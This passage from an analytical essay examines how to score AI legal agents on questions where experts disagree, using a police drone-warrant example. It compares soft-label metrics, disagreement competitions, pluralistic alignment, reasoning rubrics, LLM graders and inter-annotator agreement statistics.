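CE(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ

The symbol Σₖ means a sum over the possible answers. The result is large when the model gave a low probability to answers that many panel members chose, so lower is better. A perfect match has a cross-entropy equal to the panel's own entropy, which is 0.92 for the drone question. A model that gives (0.6, 0.4) when the panel is unanimous for the first answer scores 0.74, which looks better than a perfect match on the drone question. This makes the scores hard to interpret, though it doesn't affect the ranking of models that take the same test. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. If a model goes from 99% to 99.9% sure of "yes" on the drone question, its score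 rises from 2.22 to 3.32, and at 100% it is infinite. One overconfident answer can therefore dominate the average for a whole test.

The Learning with Disagreements competitions, which test systems on data that preserves disagreements between annotators, used cross-entropy to score them in 2021 and 2023. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), the organisers dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had shown that it behaves in counterintuitive ways.

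*Total variation distance* is easier to interpret:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A model at (0.99, 0.01) is 0.32 too high on "yes" and 0.32 too low on "no", so its distance from the panel is 0.32. Baan and colleagues, including Plank, use the same measure in a 2022 paper, where they call it DistCE (distribution calibration error). The 2025 competition used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the absolute differences without halving the sum and is therefore twice as large.

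*Soft accuracy* turns the distance into a score where higher is better:

SA(p, q) = Σₖ min(pₖ, qₖ)

To compute soft accuracy, the tester takes, for each possible answer, the smaller of the share of the panel that chose it and the probability the model gave it, then adds these up. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, brought the measure into language processing from satellite imaging, where one patch of ground may be part water and part land. They interpret it as the proportion of the panel's judgment that the model gets right. If the panel is unanimous and the model is certain, soft accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

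On any one question, soft accuracy equals one minus total variation distance. The smaller of two numbers a and b is half of (a + b − |a − b|). Adding this up over all the answers gives half of (1 + 1 − Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|), because the panel's shares and the model's probabilities each add up to 1. That simplifies to 1 − ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. Reporting DistCE is therefore equivalent to reporting soft accuracy.

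*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the two distributions with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H is entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ. The divergence is 0 when p and q are the same, because averaging them changes nothing, and 1 when they have no answer in common. Kurniawan and colleagues subtract the divergence from 1 to get a score where higher is better, called the Jensen-Shannon score below.

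To score a whole test, the tester averages over its N questions:

Score = (1/N) Σᵢ SA(pᵢ, qᵢ)

and does the same for the Jensen-Shannon score.

*Entropy correlation* works differently, because it needs many questions before it gives any result. The tester computes the entropy of the panel's answers and of the model's answers on every question, and then the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Writing hᵢ for the panel's entropy on question i, gᵢ for the model's, and h̄ and ḡ for their averages:

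r = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²]

A high correlation means that the model is less sure on the questions that divide the panel. This is part of *human calibration*, which requires a model to be unsure where the experts are divided, and to the same degree. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is ahead. A model that swapped the panel's "yes" and "no" shares on every question would have the same entropies as the panel, and so a correlation of 1. A model whose entropy was always a tenth of the panel's would also have a correlation of 1, even though it would be far too confident everywhere.

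### The drone question under each measure

Four models answer the drone question. One matches the panel's split, one gives the two answers equal probability, one puts nearly all its probability on the majority answer, and one puts nearly all of it on the minority answer. The figures below use the panel's exact shares, six in nine and three in nine.

| Model's answer (yes, no) | Total variation distance | Soft accuracy | Jensen-Shannon score | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
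|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.33) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 2.22 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 4.43 |

All the measures rank the models in the same order. The model that answers 50-50 ranks above the one that confidently sides with the majority, even though it gives the police no guidance. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score on contested questions by training it not to favor either side.

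How much a developer would gain from a model that always answers 50-50 depends on the questions. On soft accuracy, a 50-50 answer beats a confident answer for the majority view only when fewer than three quarters of the panel are in the majority. When the panel splits seven to two, the confident answer scores 0.79 and the 50-50 answer 0.72. When the panel is unanimous, the scores are 0.99 and 0.50. In a test made up of six-to-three and unanimous questions, the model that always answers 50-50 would come out ahead only if more than about 76% of the questions were contested. A tester who includes plenty of settled law therefore removes most of the incentive to build such a model. It would still be wise to publish the score it would get, so that readers can see how much credit a model can get without any legal knowledge.

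The table also shows how much the choice of measure affects the apparent size of an error. The last model is almost certain of an answer that two thirds of the panel reject. Its soft accuracy is 0.34 and its Jensen-Shannon score is 0.58, so if a government set the pass mark at 0.5, the model would fail on soft accuracy but pass on the Jensen-Shannon score. The two measures can also differ on milder errors. Kurniawan and colleagues give the case of an evenly split panel and a model that assigns probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the two answers. The model gets 0.7 on soft accuracy and more than 0.9 on the Jensen-Shannon score.

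The choice of scoring method can also change how real systems rank. Uma and colleagues compared training methods on several datasets and found that the best method depended critically on the form of evaluation. They concluded that even people who give up on gold labels need to agree on how to score.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

The competitions have applied this kind of scoring to real data since 2021. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and Dumitrache, 2021) describes the first as an attempt at a unified testing framework. It combined six existing datasets of text and images. More than a hundred teams downloaded the datasets, but few entered, perhaps because the organisers' own systems were hard to beat. The second, in 2023, was limited to text and to plainly subjective matters such as misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness. Thirty groups submitted predictions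 that year, and fifteen teams did in 2025.

In the 2025 edition, systems had to predict the soft label for each item in Task A and each annotator's answer in Task B. The four datasets covered sarcasm in conversation, irony on social media in nine languages, whether two questions are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators sometimes disagreed widely. For example, four annotators rated, on a scale from −5 to 5, whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same, and they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4.

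Ratings on a scale need a different measure. If every scholar on a panel chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, total variation distance would score a model that chose 4 no better than one that chose 1, since neither overlaps with the panel. The organisers therefore used the *Wasserstein distance* for sarcasm and paraphrase. It measures how much probability has to move and how far, so the model that chose 4 is one step from the panel and the model that chose 1 is four steps away. A constitutional panel that answered on a scale from "clearly lawful" to "clearly unlawful" would need a similar measure.

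Leonardelli and colleagues report these Task A results. All are distances, so lower is better. The scales differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Items | Answers per item | Best system | Same guess every time | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, yes or no | 18,778 | 2 to 21 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
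| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference, three labels | 500 | 1 to 6 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

"Same guess every time" means giving every item the soft label that was most common in the training data. The best systems beat this on every task, so it is possible to predict how people will split, at least for these tasks. The irony result is the most useful for the drone question because both involve a yes-or-no choice. Halving each distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the soft accuracy. The best system scores 0.79, the constant guess 0.74 and random guessing 0.66. Someone told only that a model had a soft accuracy of 0.79 would probably be impressed, and wouldn't know that a system that ignored the text could get 0.74.

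Predicting individual answers was harder on the irony data. The best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline of guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the paraphrase and inference data, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices, the best system had an error rate well under half the baseline's. The top three systems on those two datasets all used the explanations.

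The three leading systems overall, Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter, all built their soft labels by first predicting individual annotators' answers. Opt-ICL, the winner, gave a language model as many of each annotator's earlier answers as would fit. Its makers found that these examples accounted for large gains, while demographic details such as age and gender added almost nothing. Another team sampled many outputs from a model. Averaging or voting over them reliably helped, but choosing the single best output, a method that works in mathematics, did not work here.

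The competition's results don't transfer easily to a government testing an agent. The systems were trained on the competition's data, and Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test had already appeared in the training data. A police department would be testing a finished product on questions from a panel whose judgments were not in the product's training data. The results support the scoring method because it separates better systems from worse ones on real disagreements. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot could predict how constitutional scholars divide.

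### Which measure agrees with lawyers

Kurniawan and colleagues have done the most direct work on how to choose between the measures. They prove that soft accuracy can never exceed the Jensen-Shannon score. The proof starts from an inequality that Jianhua Lin published in 1991, which in this case states that

Σₖ min(½pₖ, ½qₖ) ≤ ½(1 − JSD(p, q))

Doubling both sides leaves soft accuracy on the left and the Jensen-Shannon score on the right. Since this holds for every question, it holds for the average. When they drew distributions at random, the correlations between the two measures were above 0.9, so the Jensen-Shannon score usually ranks models in a similar order but gives them all higher scores. They consider this potentially misleading because a wrong prediction can score close to the maximum of 1.

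They then compared 14 ways of training a model on data with disagreement, using six datasets. Five are public and cover hate speech about Brexit, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, moral sentiment, and a set of inference questions with a hundred answers each. The two simplest methods, training on the soft labels and treating each person's answer as a separate example, did best. Both beat training on the majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. This gives some support to Aroyo and Welty's claim that disagreement carries information. However, the result partly reflects the choice of measures, because four of the six reward matching the split in people's answers, and most of the exceptions came from the two that compare only the top answer.

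The sixth dataset, the only legal one, holds about 11,000 requests for help that members of the public sent to Justice Connect, an Australian charity that provides free legal assistance. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers read each request and chose which of 33 areas of law applied, such as neighbourhood disputes or residential tenancies. Their agreement was modest, at 0.454 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the lawyers' different specialisms and experience. They assume, without testing it, that every answer is valid because a registered lawyer gave it. Sorting a problem into an area of law is also much easier than deciding what a constitution requires.

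Because a request can fall under several areas at once, the score used here is soft micro F1, a more general form of soft accuracy. It is twice the overlap between the lawyers' shares and the model's, divided by the total of both, and it equals soft accuracy when each question has exactly one answer. On the legal data, a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on majority votes scored 0.98 on the Jensen-Shannon measure but 0.65 on soft micro F1. Most of the 33 areas obviously don't apply to any given request, and the model probably gets most of its Jensen-Shannon score from leaving them out.

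To find out which measure to trust, Kurniawan and colleagues asked 18 lawyers to compare training methods. For each comparison, a lawyer read a request, chose the relevant areas of law, and then saw the results of two methods side by side and picked the more accurate, or both, or neither. The researchers used these judgments, about 1,200 in all, to rank the 13 methods that suit this kind of data. They then checked how closely each measure's scores matched the lawyers' preferences, once for RoBERTa, a small older language model, and once for Llama 3.

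| Measure | Correlation with lawyers, RoBERTa | Correlation with lawyers, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary micro F1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that soft micro F1 and the Jensen-Shannon score are among the best measures, and they recommend reporting both, with soft micro F1 first when readers need a figure they can interpret. *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where one of them works, also presents the lawyers' test as strengthening the case for soft micro F1.

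The results are less encouraging. For RoBERTa, soft micro F1 barely beats the ordinary version, which ignores how the lawyers split, and the Jensen-Shannon score does worse than both. For Llama 3, the soft measures are ahead, but none of the correlations is statistically significant, and each rests on only 13 training methods. The only firm negative finding is that entropy correlation did badly with both models. This is unsurprising, because it doesn't distinguish a model that agrees with the panel from one that reverses the panel's split.

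A tester would therefore have to choose soft accuracy for the drone question mainly for its clarity. It has a plain meaning, a fixed range and no infinite penalties, and a developer can check it by hand. Nobody appears to have tested whether constitutional scholars comparing two models' answers would prefer the one with the higher soft accuracy.

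## The case for accepting any defensible answer or grading the reasoning

Law schools have long marked contested questions without using an answer key or counting how many experts hold each view. If an exam asks whether the police needed a warrant to use a drone, a student can get top marks for arguing either side. Nagl (2026) explains in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. Courts fully review whether examiners have followed this rule. They give examiners much more freedom to judge how persuasive the argument was, so a defensible but thinly argued answer can still get a low mark.

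By this standard, a model facing a contested question should present the serious views and reason well about them. Its probabilities need not match the panel's six-to-three split, which depends partly on who happened to be on the panel. A police officer who asks about drones probably needs to know the arguments more than how many experts took each side.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things that people might want from a model when humans disagree.

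An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the drone question, such a model would explain both readings of "home". A *steerable* model adopts a perspective on request. It would base its answer on the constitution's words for one user and on their purpose for another. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it would answer "yes" two-thirds of the time.

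Soft accuracy and the other distance measures test only distributional pluralism. A model that gives one-word answers in the right proportions matches the panel perfectly, but no user learns that there are two views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the three kinds of pluralism as separate empirical claims that need separate evidence. To test for Overton pluralism, a tester needs a validated set of viewpoints but doesn't need to know how common each one is.

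Sorensen and colleagues think matching proportions is useful mainly for simulating a population, for example when trying out a survey. They add that random variation is undesirable when people need tight control over a model's behaviour, as they surely do with a government agent. A police department that asks the same question about the same garden three times should get the same answer each time.

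Presenting the range of views can create false balance if the range is so wide that a fringe view gets the same space as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, although this reintroduces the proportions. Other researchers have since trained models to present several views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant to work even for a single small model.

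### Scoring by an acceptance set

Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. One of Sorensen and colleagues' suggestions is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. With an expert panel, this gives a simple scoring rule. If pₖ is the panel's share for answer k, and t is the threshold, the *acceptance set* contains every answer with enough support:

A(t) = {k : pₖ ≥ t}

A model's score on the question is the total probability it gives to the answers in that set. A model that gives a single answer scores 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't.

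On the drone question, three of nine scholars (33%) support "no", so that answer passes a 20% threshold but fails a 40% one.

| Model's answer (yes, no) | Score at 20% | Score at 40% | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 20%, a model that is certain the police needed a warrant and a model that is certain they didn't both get full marks. With a threshold of 40%, the second model gets nothing, and a model that matches the panel exactly loses a third of the credit. The higher threshold accepts only the majority answer, as an answer key would.

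The threshold also lets a single vote change the score sharply. With nine scholars, a view needs two votes to pass at 20% and four to pass at 40%. If a view has two votes and one of those scholars changes their mind, a model that holds it drops from full marks to zero at the 20% threshold, while its soft accuracy changes by at most 0.11. I know of no principle for choosing the right threshold, so it would help to set it before seeing any results and to publish the scores at several others.

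A more basic problem is that when both answers to a yes-or-no question are acceptable, every model gets full marks, even one that guesses at random. The question therefore can't distinguish better models from worse ones.

Longer answers give the tester more to assess. Sorensen and colleagues propose extracting the views from a written response and calculating its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the views presented that are acceptable, and recall is the share of the acceptable views that the response presents. At the 20% threshold, a response that argues only that a warrant is required has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A response that presents both sides scores 1 on both measures. If it also claims that the constitution doesn't bind the police at all, its precision falls to 0.67. This method rewards a model for reporting the dispute, but not for explaining it well.

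### What a single reading leaves out

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives a reason to care about recall. The phrase "ambiguity collapse" refers to cases where a model applies only one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate people would otherwise have about it.

The main legal example Gur-Arieh and colleagues use is *Snell*, a US insurance dispute that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning, and it answered that the installation could count as landscaping. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there was one right answer for even a reliable model to find, whereas critics of this use of AI often object that the models are unreliable. "Landscaping" can mean improving how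 land looks, maintaining what grows there or altering the environment. A judge would normally compare these meanings and publish reasons for choosing one, and others could then criticise the reasons or appeal.

They describe losses at three levels. First, people stop working through the alternatives themselves, and the power to settle what words mean passes from accountable judges to the companies that build the models. Second, the reader of the answer no longer sees the rival readings and may take the model's value judgment for a fact about language. Third, one reading can become the default everywhere over time. Courts can avoid settling a meaning too early, for example by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to hear it until the wider debate has matured, but a chatbot that answers every question immediately does not hold back in this way.

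Human experts also settle on single readings, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often do so to be useful. They think models are different because they are cheap and always available, people tend to treat their answers as final, and nobody can appeal those answers. They also reject the idea that agreement between models would solve the problem, because agreement makes a choice between values look like the only correct reading. They would have been no less worried if the five models in He and colleagues' experiment had always agreed.

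This is a conceptual argument with illustrations, and measuring the harms is left to others. It is also stronger for AI that gives advice than for AI that acts. ChatGPT could have listed several meanings of "landscaping", but an agent in charge of a drone must either launch it or wait. The argument counts against scoring that simply accepts any defensible answer, because a model that hides the dispute still gets full marks for picking either side.

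### Sixteen contracts professors

If opposite answers can both pass, the tester needs another way to tell good responses from bad ones. The obvious option is to have experts judge their quality, which Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) tested in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*.

The researchers invited all sixty professors who had recently taught contracts from the same casebook, and sixteen, from fourteen US law schools, took part. Each wrote eight questions of the kind first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose forty, ten each on cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty at a similar length. Only NotebookLM had access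 to the casebook.

The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, never including their own. They had to choose the answer they would rather give a student and could flag either one as harmful to learning. Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors' answers, and NotebookLM won 74.75%. Individual professors won between 2.96% and 51.15% of theirs. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers in at least 56% of comparisons. The average rate of harm flags was 3.53% for the AI systems and 12.06% for the professors, whose individual rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%.

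An answer written in three minutes without research is hardly a professor's best work, so the win rates are weak evidence of who knows more contract law. For grading quality, the professors' agreement with each other matters more. When two professors saw the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and about 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. Agreement was higher than the minimum that Gemini's win rate would allow, and Salinas and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared professional standard.

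That test is too easy to pass. Both numbers are calculated from the same vote counts, and the observed agreement can never fall below the minimum. For instance, if four professors split two to two, the calculated minimum is 0, but two of the six pairs still agree. Even professors who chose at random would tend to exceed the minimum.

A fairer comparison is with professors who share only a general preference for AI answers. Gemini won 74.24% of its comparisons on hypotheticals. Two professors who each chose it independently at that rate would agree 0.7424² + 0.2576² of the time, or about 62%, which is slightly below the observed 65%. On policy questions, the same calculation gives between 62% and 65%, well below the observed 77%. The check is rough because the win rates and the agreement figures cover somewhat different sets of comparisons, but it suggests that the professors shared a standard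 for explaining the policy behind a rule. The evidence that they shared one for applying the law to new facts, as the drone question requires, is much weaker.

Another result does support a common standard. Professors were more likely to choose a human answer over an AI one when the other judges rated the human author highly.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author of the study, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that "two opposing arguments can both be good". Most lawyers would accept this, but the study doesn't show that experts who disagree about an answer can agree on its quality. The professors never recorded which outcome they thought correct. The question authors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and only ten as unclear because of a vague standard or a lack of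 clear authority. One of the questions labelled clear was whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway.

Research on exam marking suggests that one expert's opinion of quality is an unreliable basis for a score, and that an average over many experts is much more reliable. Nagl describes an experiment from 1968 in which 17 American law professors, with no marking guide to follow, all marked one set of essays. The reliability of any one professor's marks was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but averaging the marks of all 17 raised it to 0.96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script with a model solution in front of them, yet the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Even a reliable average can hide a split between two groups of experts,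 as a majority vote does.

Experts can also disagree about the reasoning itself. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay on partnership law. Two examiners thought its conclusion was wrong but its reasoning was good, and gave it 4 and 3 points. A third gave it 0 for ignoring the relevant rules and citing inapplicable ones.

The findings about contracts professors probably don't apply well to constitutional law. All sixteen professors taught from the same casebook, and contract lawyers largely agree on the aim of interpretation, while constitutional scholars do not. A scholar who goes strictly by the words may think an argument from purpose is not a legal reason at all, and would then mark it as bad reasoning rather than as good reasoning for the other side. The direct test would be to have all nine scholars grade unlabelled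 essays on both sides of the drone question and check whether the six and the three rank them alike.

### Marking the argument

One reason to try grading the reasoning anyway is that answers alone reveal little about how a model reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that models with very different decision processes had similar accuracy in one domain.

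Nagl recommends rubrics (lists of marking criteria) that credit an argument whatever result it reaches. On the drone question, a model could earn points for identifying that the case depends on the meaning of "home", applying both readings to a fenced garden, and addressing the fact that anyone flying overhead could have seen the plants.

Even a neutral rubric can score answers unfairly when one defensible answer leads to more questions than another. Suppose four points are for whether the police needed a warrant, and six more are for whether an emergency excused them from getting one. A model that defensibly concludes that no warrant was necessary never reaches the emergency question. It loses six points for that conclusion if it is marked out of ten, but can get full marks for much less work if it is marked out of four. Nagl leaves the choice to a rule set by the examiner, and found no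 study that had tested automatic graders on defensible alternative solutions.

Automatic grading matters because experts are expensive, but the results so far are discouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it scored three AI-written judgments from a Polish procurement exam at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be stricter. The Thai study points to a problem that better models might not fix. Where the marking rules didn't cover an issue and the examiners split, 22 of 26 AI graders scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority reading. A tester who dropped the answer key to protect minority views could therefore end up with an AI grader that still favours the majority view.

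Checking which method of interpretation a response uses is a more modest task. Ringe (2026) built a benchmark for this in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, using 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. Four language models had to say, for a given sentence, whether the court was using each of the four methods that German lawyers traditionally recognise. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are averaged over the four models and two sets of instructions.

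| Method | What the court relies on | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The meaning of the words | 82.9 |
| Objective-teleological | The purpose of the rule and the principles behind it | 70.9 |
| Historical | What the legislator intended | 70.2 |
| Systematic | How the provision fits with others | 58.4 |

A quarter of the test examples for each method were positive, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 40. The models did clearly better than that on arguments about wording, but not much better on systematic arguments, which concern how provisions fit together. They often relied on shallow cues that can mislead, such as the German word for "wording" or the mention of a second provision. In one decision, the court noted that section 46 of the electoral law refers to a "redetermination" of the result. The court was using this to interpret section 37, which makes the argument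 systematic, even though it looks like one about the wording of section 46.

Ringe's benchmark is small, and a single doctoral researcher labelled all of it, so nobody knows how often other lawyers would have chosen the same labels. The test did not include the strongest current models. Ringe also deliberately left out whether the court had used a method soundly, because that would require a value judgment. A tester willing to accept a fair number of mistakes could use this kind of tool to check whether a response on the drone discusses both the word "home" and the purpose of protecting it, but not to judge the quality of that discussion.

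### A single standard of quality

Anyone who grades reasoning must decide what counts as good reasoning, and much of the disagreement among constitutional scholars is about exactly that. If the rubric gives points for discussing a law's purpose, a model that reads strictly by the words loses marks for its method. The tester is then applying a single standard to the reasoning after removing it from the answers. Wally Boston raises a related worry about the contracts study in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*. He writes that a model that reliably captures the middle of the profession may be excellent at explaining things, but that law also depends on disagreement, and some of the best teaching happens when a professor rejects the consensus.

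Scholars who disagree about the drone can still agree that a response should get the facts right, cite cases that exist, avoid contradicting itself and answer the best argument against it. A grader using only these criteria could mark down the model that wrongly claims the constitution doesn't mention homes, without deciding whether purpose matters more than wording. But the grader would have no basis for marking down a response that is careful but unpersuasive.

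To judge persuasiveness, the tester could have scholars from both camps grade the same responses and publish all their grades instead of an average. German examination law works somewhat like this, since it requires each examiner to treat every script alike but doesn't make all examiners share one marking scheme. This seems to me a good reply to the objection, but a laborious one. The spread of grades is again a soft label, now for the quality of an argument, and the scholars would have to read every response from every new model. With a soft label for the answer itself, the scholars vote once, and the tester can score any number of models against the result.

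## Whether a split among lawyers reflects a real dispute or error

A six-to-three split on the drone question may reflect settled, opposing views of what the constitution protects, or it may come partly from carelessness or missing facts. One of the three scholars who answered "no" may have missed the sentence about the fence, and another may have pictured a drone too high up to photograph anything except lawn. If both would have answered "yes" after a second look, the panel's real division is eight to one. A soft label of (0.67, 0.33) is worth matching only if the split reflects the law or views that lawyers hold steadily, because otherwise a model gets credit for reproducing noise.

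There are grounds to worry that a split among lawyers reflects error. In the survey by Uma and colleagues, ambiguity explained only about an eighth of annotators' disagreements over pronouns. Legal experts are probably more careful than most annotators, but their task is also much harder.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer. If n experts answer a question and nₖ of them choose answer k, then

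A = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Nine scholars make 36 pairs. On the drone question, 15 pairs agree on "yes" and 3 agree on "no", so raw agreement is 18 out of 36, or 50%. For a whole test, the tester averages raw agreement over the questions. But two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would also agree half the time, so raw agreement means little without a comparison with chance.

Kappa makes that comparison:

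κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Jacob Cohen proposed the measure in 1960 for two annotators, with Aₑ = Σₖ aₖbₖ, where aₖ and bₖ are the shares of questions on which the first and second annotator chose answer k. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971 by pooling everyone's answers, with Aₑ = Σₖ p̄ₖ², where p̄ₖ is the share of all answers that were k.

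Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha still works when some experts skip some questions, and on a rating scale it can count adjacent ratings as a smaller disagreement than ratings at opposite ends. When every expert answers every yes-or-no question, alpha equals Fleiss's kappa (κ) plus (1 − κ)/N, where N is the total number of answers. With nine scholars and a hundred questions, that adds only about 0.001 at most.

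Published figures show how large the allowance for chance can be. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, three law-trained annotators choosing among three options had a pairwise agreement of 69.08% and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.474. Rearranging the formula gives

Aₑ = (Aₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.6908 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.474) ≈ 0.41

Two annotators drawing answers at random from the pool would therefore have agreed about 41% of the time. With three equally popular options, the figure would have been 33%, so the annotators must have used some options more than others. Their actual agreement was 28 percentage points above chance, slightly less than half of the possible 59.

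The allowance for chance has an awkward effect when almost all the answers are the same. Suppose two lawyers answer 100 questions and agree on 90. Of the other ten, each lawyer alone says "yes" to five.

| Question set | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

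In the lopsided set, each lawyer says "yes" to 95 questions, and two people saying "yes" at random that often would agree 90.5% of the time. The kappa below zero is correct in a narrow sense, because the lawyers never agreed on which questions deserve a "no", but a reader who saw only the kappa would underestimate how often they agreed. A constitutional test in which nearly every proposed action is lawful would have the same problem, so the tester should publish the raw agreement and the balance of answers along with kappa.

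None of these statistics shows why people disagree. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) had law students read French custody judgments and record where the courts had decided each child should live. Each judgment has a definite outcome, so every disagreement came from a mistake. Some students lost track of which earlier ruling still applied, or which child a passage concerned. The students' kappa was 0.64 for trial court outcomes and 0.89 for appeal court outcomes. The three legal experts who checked the Chinese benchmark by Cui and colleagues had a kappa of 0.610, close to the students' 0.64, but that number doesn't show whether the experts were also making mistakes.

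### Two lawyers reading the same facts

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) looked directly for the causes of disagreement in *From Dissonance to Insights*. They gave two specialists in European human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One had been a case lawyer at the Court, and the other had trained there and later became a visiting professor. The specialists separately predicted the outcome for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state had allegedly breached, and highlighted the passages that supported each prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs.

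The researchers compared the highlighting word by word, leaving out common words such as "the". Cohen's kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs reached the band conventionally called "moderate", which starts at about 0.4. Part of the disagreement comes from how much each lawyer highlighted. One highlighted 485 words per pair on average and the other 373, so they could not have matched exactly even with the same view of the case. Picking out the relevant words from a text of nearly 2,800 is also a much more demanding test of agreement than answering yes or no.

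With the two lawyers' help, Xu and colleagues drew up a list of possible causes.

| Source | Cause | How it arises in a legal case |
|---|---|---|
| The material | Genuine ambiguity | The law supports more than one reading |
| The material | The way the text was written | Court staff summarise the facts at length, repetitively or from one angle |
| The material | Missing context | Annotators don't know exactly what the applicant complained about |
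| The annotator | Noise | Attention slips, or the software gets in the way |
| The annotator | Subjectivity | Training, experience and personal values differ |
| The annotator | Change over time | The annotator's mind changes, or the case law does |

Most of these causes would make a soft label worse. A tester would want to keep splits caused by genuine ambiguity, and perhaps those caused by different legal training, but remove those caused by noise or missing context.

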